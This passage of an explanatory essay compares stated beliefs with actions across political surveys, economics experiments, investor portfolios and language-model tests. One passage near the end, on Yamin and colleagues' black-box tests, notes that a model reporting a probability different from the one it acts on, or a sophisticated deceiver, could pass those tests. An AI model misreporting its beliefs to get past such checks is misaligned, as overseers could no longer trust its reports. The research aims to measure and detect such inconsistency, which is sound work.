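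The study suggests another reason why ordinary religious belief often seems to have little effect on what people do. *There is more to belief than Van Leeuwen believes*, a later commentary by Levy, argues that the content of a belief explains many such cases, though far from all. Someone who believes "the world will end on 21 May" has an obvious reason to refuse money that would arrive in June. "God is everywhere" has no obvious consequence for that choice, so a person could be completely certain of it and still wait four weeks for the 500 dollars.

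## Money and stated beliefs in political surveys, games and investing

Camping's followers gave up money because of the prophecy, which makes their choices better evidence of what they believed than their words alone. People who answer a political survey usually give up nothing, whatever they say. A Republican who thinks the economy is doing well under a Democratic president can say it is doing badly because he enjoys criticising the president. Political scientists call it *expressive responding* when people answer a survey to show loyalty or feeling rather than to report what they think is true. If it is common, Democrats and Republicans disagree about the facts less than surveys suggest. Researchers have tried to find out how common it is by paying people to answer correctly.

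### Paying for accuracy

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, asked representative samples of Americans about facts such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the price of gas. In 2004 they offered some of their 618 respondents $1 for each correct answer, and in 2008 they offered a third of 1,511 respondents $2. George W. Bush was president both times, so Republicans had a motive to understate economic problems and Democrats to exaggerate them. Prior and colleagues called an error "congenial" if it suited the respondent's party, and measured bias as the percentage of congenial errors minus the percentage of uncongenial ones.

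Without payment, 39.6% of answers were congenial errors and 28.1% were uncongenial errors, a bias of 11.5 points. Paying people a dollar or two cut the bias almost in half, to 6.1 points. Looking up the answers is unlikely to explain the drop, because people had only about a minute per question.

Another third of the 2008 sample got no money but read a message saying that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy was really important. The message reduced bias about as much as the money did.

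| 2008 survey | Congenial errors | Correct | Uncongenial errors | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or message | 38.3% | 33.2% | 28.4% | 9.9 |
| Message asking for accuracy | 34.9% | 33.5% | 31.6% | 3.4 |
| 2 dollars per correct answer | 34.1% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 3.8 |

The message asking for accuracy hardly changed the share of correct answers. It mostly replaced errors that suited people's own party with errors that didn't. If people had been hiding facts they knew, the message should have produced more correct answers, so it seems that many of them were guessing. A Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate might reason that it must be high because a Republican is president, and sincerely report that biased guess. Asked to be careful, she might notice that this is a poor way to estimate unemployment.

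Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, found a similar effect with different questions and samples. Paying for correct answers cut the gap between the parties by just over half. In a second experiment, they also paid people for answering "don't know", and the gap shrank by about 80%.

The second payment matters because it gives people who don't know the answer a reason to say so. Suppose a correct answer pays 1 dollar, and a Republican has no idea which of four answers is correct. Each is worth 25 cents to him on average, so he may as well choose the one that makes his party look good. If "don't know" pays 30 cents, he earns more on average by choosing it than by guessing. The further fall in the gap therefore suggests that many partisan answers came from people who had no firm belief about the fact.

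### Photographs of two inaugurations

Lying is easier to identify when nobody could honestly get the answer wrong. In January 2017 Donald Trump's press secretary claimed that Trump's inauguration had drawn the largest audience ever, although photographs showed a much bigger crowd at Barack Obama's in 2009. Within days, Schaffner and Luks (2017) surveyed 1,388 Americans for *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*. They showed half of the respondents an unlabelled photograph of each crowd and asked which had more people. Among Trump voters, 15% gave the wrong answer, compared with 2% of Clinton voters and 3% of people who hadn't voted.

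Carelessness can explain an error rate of 2% or 3%, but it should have affected Trump voters no more than anyone else. The remaining gap of about 12 percentage points is good evidence that some people knowingly gave a false answer. Ross and Levy (2023), in *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump*, repeated the experiment more than two years after the inauguration and found the same pattern, with a smaller effect.

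The 15% may understate how willing Trump voters were to do this, because they had to recognise the photograph of his crowd to do it. Schaffner and Luks asked the other half of their sample which photograph came from which inauguration, and 41% of Trump voters got it wrong. If the same proportion in the first half thought the larger crowd was Trump's, they could support him by answering truthfully. Only the other 59% had to choose between supporting him and answering truthfully, and 15% of the whole group is about a quarter of that 59%. The estimate is rough, since some of the 41% may also have known which photograph was which.

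Researchers can also check survey answers against voting records. Mail-in voting became a partisan issue in 2020, when Republican politicians attacked it. Shino, Smith and Uribe (2022) found that a sizeable share of Florida Republicans who usually voted by mail said in a survey that they usually voted in person. Some may have misremembered, but that is unlikely for people who had voted by mail in several elections.

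### Belief in a stolen election

People who make false political claims may believe them. In *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, Graham and Yair (2022) used four online surveys, with almost 14,000 responses in total, to examine whether Republicans who said that fraud had decided the 2020 election believed it.

One of their methods was a *list experiment*, which lets people admit to a belief without revealing it to the researcher. One group saw four statements, such as "I voted in the election", and said only how many they agreed with. Another group saw the same four and a fifth, that Joe Biden had won only because of fraud. The average count was 1.173 in the first group and 1.455 in the second, which implies that about 28% of people agreed with the fifth statement. Among Republicans the estimate was 52.7%, compared with 55.0% when a separate group answered the question directly.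 If many Republicans had been pretending to believe it to fit in with their party, the anonymous figure should have been much lower. But its standard error was 4.4 points, so a moderate amount of pretending could have gone unnoticed.

Asking people to be honest also made no reliable difference, and neither did first letting them say that Biden's election was wrong for the country. That statement should have given anyone who was using the fraud question to complain about the result another way to complain.

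Graham and Yair also let people bet on their predictions. In November 2020, 26.6% of Republicans predicted that Trump would be president the day after the inauguration. The same people then chose between two tickets for a $100 draw, one that could win only if Trump was president and one that could win only if Biden was. The Trump ticket was chosen by 20.9%, about four-fifths of the share who had predicted he would be president. In July 2021, when there were rumours that Trump would return to office by the end of August, 14.9% of Republicans predicted this without a bet. In a separate group choosing tickets for a $500 draw, 14.5% bet on his return.

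These bets were worth much less than the prizes suggest. If one winner was drawn from the 1,049 people in the first survey, a ticket was worth less than 10 cents even to someone certain of the outcome. The second draw had a bigger prize but 4,885 participants, so a ticket was again worth about 10 cents. A loyal Republican could easily give that up. People may focus more on the size of a prize than on their chance of winning it, but the bets would be more convincing if everyone who chose correctly had won a few dollars.

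Someone's choice of ticket also doesn't show how confident they are. Anyone who thinks Trump's return is more than 50% likely should choose the Trump ticket, whether they put the chance at 51% or 99%. Graham and Yair found that about half of the people who endorsed the fraud claim accepted it confidently, while the others thought it was probably true. We expect the confident group to behave differently from the others, even though both groups answered sincerely.

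### When payment rewards a different answer

Graham and Yair used bets on the future because paying for correct answers requires somebody to decide what is correct. Suppose a man believes that the government fakes its unemployment figures and that the true rate is 15%. A researcher offers him $2 for the right answer. He expects the researcher to use the official figure, so he will earn more by giving it. His answer then looks less partisan, but it reflects what he thinks the researcher believes, and his own belief about unemployment hasn't changed.

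This could explain part of the effect Prior and colleagues found. Even their message that offered no payment told people that the government collects statistics and that the researchers wanted to know whether this information was reaching the public. Someone who distrusted the statistics could have taken that as a request for the official number. The problem is less serious for the price of gas, which people can see for themselves, and most serious for conspiracy theories, where one side rejects the usual authorities.

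Both sides can agree on who is president on a given day, so people can bet on that without guessing what the researcher thinks. But that is a different question from whether fraud decided the election. A Republican may be certain that it did and also certain that no court will do anything about it, in which case he should bet on Biden.

Matthew Graham later used the same approach for economic forecasts, as Dolan (2025) describes in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*. In spring 2025, more than 2,800 Americans predicted growth, unemployment and inflation figures that the government hadn't yet published. Without payment, Republicans were 0.44 standard deviations more optimistic than Democrats. When a correct forecast earned 2 dollars, the gap was 0.38, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The bonus made people spend longer on the questions and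 look up more information, but they still disagreed along party lines, which suggests that most of the disagreement was sincere.

### How common expressive responding is

Across 44 US studies, average answers from Democrats and Republicans differed by about 19% of the response scale. Payments, requests for honesty and other methods of reducing expressive responding cut this gap to about 14%, roughly a quarter less. Paying for correct answers had the strongest effect, removing about a third of the gap, while none of the list experiments found clear evidence of expressive responding. The overall reduction of a quarter may understate how common expressive responding is, since a small payment may not persuade everyone to be honest, or overstate it if some people gave the answers they guessed the researcher wanted.

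The studies don't settle why people respond expressively. Whether people are lying or guessing in their party's favour, strong partisans should do it more than weak ones because they care more about their party. Better-educated people should also do it more because they are more likely to know which answer helps which side. Neither pattern appears clearly in the pooled data. Prior and colleagues did find that accuracy incentives reduced bias mainly among people who knew a lot about politics, but this result comes from one survey.

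Garrett, Bond and Nisbet (2025), in *Self-Reported Exposure and Beliefs About Misinformation Across a U.S. Presidential Election Cycle*, looked for expressive responding without paying anyone. They invented false claims about each party and asked the same people about them in eight surveys around the 2020 election. Someone answering purely out of loyalty should accept any invented claim that makes the other party look bad and reject any that makes their own look bad. People believed the two kinds at similar rates, so Garrett and colleagues concluded that expressive responding is relatively rare. But loyal supporters may not bother to endorse an unfamiliar rumour, and may be much more willing to repeat a claim that their party's leader makes every day.

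People can answer sincerely and still be wrong. Graham and Yair (2025), in *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, studied how well people can tell statements of fact from statements of opinion. Partisans often call an opinion a fact because they agree with it. They did this less after they had a chance to say whether they agreed, but they didn't become more accurate overall. The accuracy message in 2008 also removed some of the partisanship without making people more accurate.

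### Making honesty the best-paid answer

Paying for correct answers works for questions with a definite answer, but a person who thinks an event is 70% likely is neither right nor wrong when it happens. To reward honest probabilities, researchers use a *proper scoring rule*, a payment formula under which people earn the most on average by stating the probability they believe.

One obvious formula for paying people based on the probabilities they state gives them a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a researcher pays 10 dollars times the stated probability $r$ if the event happens, and 10 dollars times $1-r$ if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event is 70% likely expects to earn 5.80 dollars if she says 70%, but 7 dollars if she says 100%.

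The *quadratic scoring rule* avoids this by making the penalty grow with the square of the error. If the top payment is 10 dollars, she receives $10\,[1-(1-r)^2]$ if the event happens and $10\,[1-r^2]$ if it doesn't. When her actual degree of belief is $p$, her expected payment is

$$10\left[1 - p(1-r)^2 - (1-p)r^2\right] = 10\left[1 - p(1-p) - (r-p)^2\right].$$

The number she states affects only the last term, $(r-p)^2$. That term reduces her payment unless it is zero, so her best answer is $r = p$. The table shows the results when $p$ is 0.7.

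| Probability she states | Payment if it happens | Payment if it doesn't | Average payment she expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $7.50 | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| 60% | $8.40 | $6.40 | $7.80 |
| **70%** | **$9.10** | **$5.10** | **$7.90** |
| 80% | $9.60 | $3.60 | $7.80 |
| 100% | $10.00 | $0.00 | $7.00 |

An honest answer earns her the most on average, but saying 60% or 80% instead loses her only 10 cents, which may be too little to justify much thought. The rule also works only if she cares solely about her average payment. Someone who dislikes risk will move her answer towards 50%, where she gets the same amount either way. For example, if the value of money to her rises with its square root, so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before, her best answer is about 65%.

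### Whether players act on the beliefs they state

Economists have used this rule to compare beliefs with choices in games. A player's *best response* is the action that earns the most on average, given what the player expects the others to do. Suppose two players each choose green or red without seeing the other's choice. The first player earns 6 dollars if both choose green, 5 if both choose red, and 3 if their choices differ. If she thinks her opponent will choose green with probability $p$, she expects $3+3p$ dollars from green and $5-2p$ from red. Green is better when $p$ is above 0.4, which is her decision threshold. If she says her opponent is 70% likely to choose green but then chooses red, her choice doesn't fit her stated belief, under which red earns 1.50 dollars less than green on average.

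Nyarko and Schotter (2002), in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, had pairs of people play a two-action game 60 times. Before each round, players stated the probability of each move by their opponent and earned money for accuracy under a quadratic scoring rule. About 75% of their actions were best responses to the beliefs they had just stated. These stated beliefs also predicted their choices better than beliefs that the researchers calculated from the opponents' past moves.

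Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, found much less agreement. Their participants played 14 different games with three actions each and saw no results until the end. In almost half of the games, they did not choose the best response to their own stated beliefs. Rey-Biel (2009), in *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games*, used ten games, also with three actions each and no repetition, and found that 67% of actions were best responses to stated beliefs.

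These percentages aren't directly comparable, because a player choosing at random would best-respond half the time with two actions and a third of the time with three. Suppose a share $s$ of choices follow the stated belief and the rest are random. With two actions, the expected rate of best responses is $s + (1-s)/2$, which is 75% when $s$ is 50%.

| Experiment | Actions per game | Best responses | Rate if choosing at random | Share following the stated belief |
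|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyarko and Schotter | 2 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker | 3 | Just over half | 33% | About 30% |
| Rey-Biel | 3 | 67% | 33% | About 50% |

The difference between the first experiment and Rey-Biel's therefore disappears. The model is crude, since people who make mistakes don't choose completely at random, but it shows that the 75% is less impressive than it appears.

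Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker argue that the rate was lower in their experiment because people saw the games differently in the two tasks, paying more attention to the opponent's payoffs when predicting than when choosing. A player might first choose the action with the highest average payoff, as if the opponent were equally likely to make any move. When asked for a prediction, she considers the game more carefully from the opponent's side and sees that one move is much better for him. Random mistakes alone don't explain the mismatch between beliefs and actions, which remained after the researchers allowed for such mistakes in a statistical model.

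Rey-Biel's games were probably easier. In many of them the two players' payoffs always added up to the same total, so a player could work out the opponent's payoffs from her own. This also left less room for motives other than earning more. When the total varies, a player may choose an action that earns her less because it gives both players a good result. She can believe what she says and still appear not to act on it, like the fair-minded proposers in Manski's example. The players in Nyarko and Schotter's experiment instead had the advantage of 60 rounds of practice with the same game.

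Asking people for their beliefs may change how they play. Predicting an opponent's move might prompt a player to think about it when she otherwise wouldn't, which would make her play match her stated beliefs more than it usually does. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker checked for this and found mostly insignificant effects. Paying people for both their predictions and their play can also lead them to hedge. A player who will lose money in the game if her opponent chooses red can overstate the probability of red, so that she earns more for her prediction if that happens. Experimenters can prevent this by paying for only one of the two tasks, chosen at random.

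In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) test language models for the same kind of consistency. They say researchers often judge methods of eliciting beliefs by how well the answers predict actions. But if we keep only the methods whose answers match behaviour, we can't use them to find out how often people's beliefs and behaviour differ. By that standard, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's results would look like a measurement failure, even if their participants really did think differently when predicting and when choosing.

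### Investors who expect high returns but buy few shares

Stakes in the laboratory are small, and economists have also looked for consistency between beliefs and actions where people have much more to lose, such as in household spending. Koh, Monninger and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Economy through Colored Glasses*, find that Americans' expectations for the national economy are partisan but their expectations for their own finances are not. They argue that this helps explain why large swings in economic sentiment lead to little change in spending. A Democrat can sincerely expect a recession under a Republican president and still buy a car, because she doesn't expect to lose her own job.

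Share prices are a better case, because shareholders have a direct interest in how the market performs. In *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2021) repeatedly surveyed clients of the investment company Vanguard about the stock market returns they expected. They matched the answers to the clients' account records, so they didn't have to rely on clients' own reports of what they owned.

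Investors who expected higher returns did hold more shares, but the relationship was weak. For each extra percentage point of expected return over the next year, the share of a portfolio in stocks was only about 0.7 percentage points higher. A standard model of investment, due to the economist Robert Merton, gives an idea of how large the difference should be. The fraction of wealth to put in stocks is

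$$\frac{\mu - r_f}{\gamma\sigma^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the expected return on stocks, $r_f$ is the return on a safe asset, $\gamma$ measures how much the investor dislikes risk, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of stock returns. If $\sigma$ is 20% and $\gamma$ is 4, a plausible value, each extra point of expected return should raise the fraction by 0.01/(4 × 0.04), or 6.25 percentage points. That is about nine times what Giglio and colleagues found.

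Strong risk aversion would make investors respond less, but their coefficient of risk aversion, $\gamma$, would have to be about 36 to produce the observed figure. An investor that averse to risk would put only 3.5% of her money in stocks even if she expected them to beat the safe asset by 5 points a year, while the investors in this sample typically held well over half.

Noise in the answers could also contribute to the gap. If people state their expectations imprecisely, the observed response equals the true response multiplied by the reliability of the answers. That reliability would have to be about .11 to turn 6.25 into 0.7. Giglio and colleagues found that optimists tended to stay optimistic and pessimists pessimistic from one survey to the next, which wouldn't happen if the answers were nearly all noise. So measurement error probably explains some of the gap, but not most of it.

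Inattention also explains some of the gap. Investors who logged in to their accounts or traded more often had portfolios that followed their beliefs more closely. Changes in an investor's expectations did little to predict when she would trade, but when she did trade, they helped predict whether she bought or sold shares, and how much. This fits an investor who rarely thinks about her portfolio but acts on her beliefs when she does. Ben, too, could have acted on what he knew about the bridge if he had remembered it as he set off.

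Taxes can also weaken the relationship between investors' expectations and their investments. Selling shares that have risen in value can mean paying tax on the gain, and a modest change in expectations may not justify that. The relationship was stronger in retirement accounts, where investors can trade without an immediate tax bill. Investors who held back for this reason were acting reasonably given their beliefs, and the simple model should have included the tax.

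The survey also asked people how confident they were in their answers, and the portfolios of the more confident investors followed their expectations more closely. Acting cautiously on an uncertain forecast is reasonable, but ordinary uncertainty can explain only part of the gap. In Merton's model, being unsure of the average return adds to the risk of holding stocks. If an investor's uncertainty about the average has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the predicted response falls only from 6.25 to 5. Lowering it to 0.7 would take a standard deviation of about 56 points, and hardly anyone is that unsure.

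An unconfident investor may instead have given a number because the survey asked for one, much as Prior and colleagues' respondents guessed the unemployment rate. She might say 10% and invest as she would have if nobody had asked. Confident people may also report their expectations more precisely, which would strengthen the observed relationship even if everyone acted on their beliefs to the same extent. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask each investor the same question several times in slightly different forms. If unconfident investors gave consistent answers and still didn't act on them, imprecise reporting wouldn't be the reason.

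## Whether language models decide by the probabilities they state

Researchers could ask investors the same question many times to find out whether they mean the returns they state, but people remember their earlier answers. A language model is a program, like the one behind ChatGPT, that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In these experiments, it can draw only on its training and the current conversation, so researchers can ask the same model again in a new conversation, where it has no record of its earlier answer.

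This allows a cleaner comparison of words and actions than researchers can make with people. They can describe a patient to a model and ask how likely he is to have heart disease, then describe him again in a separate conversation and ask for a diagnosis. The first question can't affect the diagnosis, whereas asking players in an economics experiment to predict an opponent's move may change how those players act. The model also can't learn anything new about the patient between the two answers, unlike the woman with the umbrella, who learned something new when she saw black clouds.

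Repeating a question matters because a model's answers are partly random. When Yamin and colleagues asked four models for the same probability several times, the answers typically had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. As with people, a single mismatch between a stated probability and a decision is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't decide by the probabilities it states.

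Nobody knows what preferences a model has, if any, which makes it hard to tell whether it acts on the probabilities it states. Economists can assume that participants prefer more money, and proper scoring rules depend on that assumption, but a researcher can't credibly pay a model. Suppose a model puts the chance of heart disease at 30% and diagnoses it anyway. The diagnosis may not depend on the stated probability, or the model may be treating a missed case as far worse than a false alarm. Some researchers therefore tell the model what each outcome is worth. Yamin and colleagues instead look for mismatches that no reasonable preferences could explain.

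### Bets against stated confidence

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to estimate the probability of events from questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. The questions had opened after the models' training data ended. The researchers then showed the models the site's own probability as a market price and asked them to bet up to 100 dollars to maximise a stated payoff.

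If a model gives an event a 70% chance and the market price implies 60%, it should bet on the event, because the price is too low. If the price implies 80%, it should bet against the event, even though it thinks the event is likely. In tests by Pal and colleagues, no model chose the side its stated confidence favoured in more than 79% of its bets, and the GPT models chose the wrong side more often than not. The models mostly chose the same sides when the researchers changed the payoff they were to maximise, so the bets weren't random.

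In a warm-up with a fair coin and a lopsided price, six of the seven models always chose the right side, so most of them could do the basic arithmetic. But because both sides of a fair coin are equally likely, the warm-up couldn't detect the natural mistake of betting on whatever seems likely instead of whatever the market has underpriced. A model that made this mistake would pass the warm-up and then bet on the 70% event at a price of 80%.

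Seeing the market price may also have changed the models' beliefs, since a crowd's forecast is useful evidence. That could explain small bets, but it doesn't explain well why models bet against the side their stated probabilities favored. A model that moved from 70% to 65% after seeing a price of 60% should still bet on the event. It would have to adopt the market's figure completely to have no reason to prefer either side.

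Pal and colleagues also gave models trivia questions and a search tool, and told them the tool would return correct answers. Models generally searched more when they were less confident, but the relationship was moderate, and for some combinations of model and method of asking it was close to zero. In a third experiment, they told models that their answers were wrong. Models tended to defend answers more when they were more confident in them, but this relationship was also moderate.

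A model is *calibrated* if the things it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Better calibration was only weakly correlated with greater consistency between confidence and action (.17 on average). Pal and colleagues suggest that their ways of asking for confidence may not capture what the models act on, or that the models may have no fixed confidence.

Models' stated confidence fits their behaviour better when the action is closer to the question. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence. The models later saw their answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". Their ratings predicted that choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right.

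Ratings that only estimated correctness could still predict a model's choices, if the model withheld every answer rated below some threshold. Kumaran therefore calculated a separate measure of the evidence for each answer from the probabilities the model gave the possible answers, then removed the part of the ratings that this measure could explain. What remained still predicted the model's choice but hardly predicted whether the answer was correct. So the ratings seem partly to express a readiness to stand by an answer, which makes them closer to a belief that guides action than Pal's results would suggest, but further from an estimate of the truth.

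### What a decision reveals beyond the number

Yamin and colleagues wanted tests that didn't require knowing a model's preferences. If a model acts on the probability it states, that probability should sum up everything the model has inferred about whether the patient is ill. A probability that does this is *sufficient*. Once we know it, the model's decision should give us no further information about whether the patient is ill.

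Suppose a model gives 200 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 60 of them, or exactly 30%, turn out to have it.

| The model's decision | Patients | Patients who are ill | Share who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses heart disease | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| Does not diagnose it | 120 | 20 | 17% |

The stated probability is right on average, but the patients the model diagnosed are three times as likely to be ill as the others. The model must therefore be using information from the patients' descriptions that the stated probability doesn't reflect. Giving more weight to missed illnesses can't explain the difference, because that would lead the model to diagnose more of the 200 patients without helping it pick out the ones who are ill.

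The test assumes that the value of a decision depends only on the decision and on whether the patient is ill. A model might instead weigh a missed diagnosis more heavily in older patients. If its stated probability also failed to account for age, its decisions would contain information about the illness that the stated probability lacked, even without hidden beliefs. Yamin and colleagues exclude such cases because otherwise some set of preferences could explain any decisions.

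A model can also fail the test just by reporting imprecisely. If it acts on a belief of 40% but reports 30% in one conversation and 50% in another, its decisions will contain information that each reported number lacks.

### Whether choices shift in order

A model could pass the sufficiency test by stating random numbers and making random decisions, since its decisions would contain no information about anyone's health. Yamin and colleagues therefore added an ordering test, which checks whether decisions move in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises.

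With two options this is simple, because the model should diagnose the disease more often when it says the disease is more likely. Yamin and colleagues also let models defer, and it isn't obvious whether deferring should become more or less common. They get round this by giving each option a weight, $d_a$, for how much better option $a$ is when the patient is ill than when he is healthy. If $q_a(p)$ is how often the model chooses option $a$ after stating a probability $p$, then for any higher probability $p'$,

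$$\sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a \le \sum_a q_a(p')\,d_a.$$

The average weight of the model's choices should never fall as the stated probability rises. The researchers don't know the weights, so they search for any set of weights between 0 and 1 that makes the average rise at every step. The table shows a made-up example with weights of 0 for "not ill", 0.78 for deferring and 1 for "ill".

| Stated probability | "Not ill" | Defers | "Ill" | Average weight |
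|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.17 |
| Middle | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.51 |
| High | 10% | 20% | 70% | 0.86 |

Deferring becomes more common and then less common, but the average rises by about 0.34 at each of the two steps, so the choices are strictly ordered. These weights make the smaller step as large as possible. If the model had made the same choices in the high group as in the low group, the average would have ended where it began whatever the weights, so it could not have risen steadily.

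### Why a black-box test can show no more

A *black-box* test uses only a model's inputs and outputs. Yamin and colleagues proved that sufficiency and ordering are the only properties such a test can check by comparing the model's stated probabilities, its decisions and the true outcomes, unless researchers make assumptions about the model's preferences beyond those above.

The proof covers roughly rational agents, which tend to choose options with a high expected value but may also choose partly at random or lean towards a habitual option. Any such agent that held the stated beliefs would pass both tests. Its choices would depend on the patient only through its belief, so it would satisfy sufficiency. A higher probability of illness would raise the value of "ill" relative to "not ill", so the agent would have no reason to shift towards "not ill".

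To prove the converse, suppose a model passes both tests. We can invent an agent that sincerely believes whatever probability the model states and chooses each option exactly as often as the model does at that probability. The model's choices are in order, so some set of preferences would lead a roughly rational agent to choose this way. Because the stated probability is sufficient, copying these frequencies also reproduces how often each decision occurs with each outcome. The agent's record is then identical to the model's, so nobody could tell from the records which of the two produced them.

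Passing both tests therefore doesn't prove that the model believes the probability it states. Suppose a model acted on one probability and always reported half of it. Halving keeps the patients in the same order and loses no information, so the model would still pass. If it reported 30% while acting on 60%, it would look like a model that believed 30% and put a lot of weight on not missing the disease. This is Manski's problem, because different combinations of beliefs and preferences can produce the same choices. Yamin and colleagues say that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass too.

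### Four medical tasks

The tests covered GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, with the two GPT-5 settings counted as separate models. Each model judged 200 cases in each of four tasks and judged every case five times. Two tasks used real records on heart disease and diabetes. The other two, on fever and crying in children, used statistical models built by a pediatrician.

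All 16 pairings of model and task failed the sufficiency test. To see how much this mattered, Yamin and colleagues used the stated probability alone to predict who was ill, then added the model's decision and measured how much the squared error fell.

| Model | Average fall in error after adding the decision | Tasks with strictly ordered choices | Change in stated probability after a new instruction (points) |
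|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 | 7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 | 9 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 | 22 |

The stronger models' stated probabilities therefore left out only a little of the information in their decisions. In half of the 16 pairings, adding the decision didn't reliably improve the prediction. Llama's average improvement was high largely because of diabetes, where adding its decisions cut the error by about 30%. Adjusting the stated probabilities to match how often patients were really ill didn't make them sufficient, which makes sense because rescaling a probability can't add information.

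Choices were strictly ordered in 9 of the 16 pairings, and in six more they could have been level in places. Only Llama's choices on fever clearly went the wrong way. No model had strictly ordered choices on diabetes.

The last column of the table shows how much the stated probabilities changed when the researchers told the models that their answers would be scored by squared error, a rule that rewards honesty. For most models, the change was no bigger than the usual variation between repeated answers. Llama's answers changed by more than twice their usual variation, so it is hard to say which of its numbers to treat as its professed belief.

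### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treated every answer as an imprecise sign of an unobserved belief and measured how well that belief explained all the answers together, rather than treating one stated number as the belief and looking for failures.

Nine models answered 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas. In the first, models judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease. In the second, they read transcripts of Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, they predicted which of two groups in a social science experiment would have the higher average result. Of the 16 questions, one asked for a probability, two offered a choice of likelihoods, and 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether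 to screen the patient.

A *latent belief* is an unobserved degree of belief that researchers infer statistically from many responses. Smolin and Wilder gave each case a single latent belief, $z$, between 0 and 1. They assumed that the stated probability varies randomly around $z$, and that the odds of a "yes" on each decision are

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{yes})}{\Pr(\text{no})} = \left(\frac{z/(1-z)}{\tau/(1-\tau)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

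Here $\tau$ is the threshold, the latent belief at which the model is equally likely to answer yes or no, and $\beta$ is how sharply its answers switch around that threshold. Suppose $\tau$ is 1/3, which is odds of 1/2, and $\beta$ is 4. A latent belief of 40% makes the odds on illness 2/3, which is 4/3 of the odds at the threshold, so the model answers yes with odds of (4/3)⁴, or about 76% of the time. At a latent belief of 25%, it answers yes only about 16% of the time. Smolin and Wilder estimated $\tau$ and $\beta$ separately for each question, without assuming that models followed their instructions.

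The researchers then tried to predict answers on cases they hadn't used for fitting. They inferred each latent belief from the three questions about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, and also did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order between 80% and 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much harder to predict.

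Giving each case a second latent number didn't improve the predictions, as it should have if a model used one belief for talking and another for acting. A single stated probability also predicted nearly as well as all the other answers together. For the best models, it recovered over 90% of those answers' predictive power above chance. If those answers ranked 90% of pairs correctly, where chance is 50%, the stated probability alone would rank more than 86% correctly.

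Wilder argues in *Do LLMs have beliefs?* that predictable behaviour is evidence of belief only if it is predictable in the way a roughly rational believer's would be, since even a clock is predictable. The formula builds in this requirement by making "yes" always more likely when the latent belief is higher. In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder left out a whole way of wording the decisions, or a whole subject area, and could still accurately predict the most capable models' decisions there. Some philosophers hold that being predictable in this way is all there is to having a belief, but the results are useful even to people who disagree.

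### The same decision in three wordings

Twelve of the 13 decisions came in matched trios, which had the same stakes but described them differently. One version stated a probability threshold, another offered a bet, and a third gave the relative cost of the two possible mistakes. In the bet, the model gained $r$ points if the patient was ill and lost 1 if he wasn't, so someone who cares only about the average result should accept when

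$$rp - (1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{1}{r+1}.$$

If missing the disease is $r$ times as bad as a false alarm, screening is worthwhile when $1-p < rp$, where $p$ is the probability of disease. This is equivalent to $p > 1/(1+r)$, so with $r = 2$ the threshold is 1/3.

| Wording when $r$ is 2 | If the model thinks illness is 25% likely | If it thinks illness is 40% likely |
|---|---|---|
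| Screen if the probability is at least 33.3% | Don't screen | Screen |
| Gain 2 points if he is ill, lose 1 if he isn't | Expect 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25, so decline | Expect 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20, so accept |
| A miss costs 2, a false alarm costs 1 | Screening costs 0.75 and not screening 0.50, so don't screen | Screening costs 0.60 and not screening 0.80, so screen |

The other trios used values of 4, 9 and 19 for $r$, with thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%. The woman with the umbrella had the 5% threshold.

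A *framing effect* occurs when different descriptions of the same decision lead to different choices. Weaker models showed clear framing effects and often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent instruction. A model might say that illness is 40% likely and recommend screening when told to use a threshold of 33.3%, but turn down the equivalent 2-to-1 bet. Smolin and Wilder point out that risk aversion could explain the refusal. If the model accepts the bet once its latent belief reaches 50%, its choices still follow a single belief, but with a higher threshold than the payoffs imply. The framing effects largely disappeared in the strongest models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, whose fitted thresholds were close to those in the instructions.

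A reluctance to bet may explain some of Pal's results, since weaker models did worst when the questions were worded as bets. But it wouldn't explain why Pal's models often bet on the opposite side, because a reluctant model would decline or bet too little.

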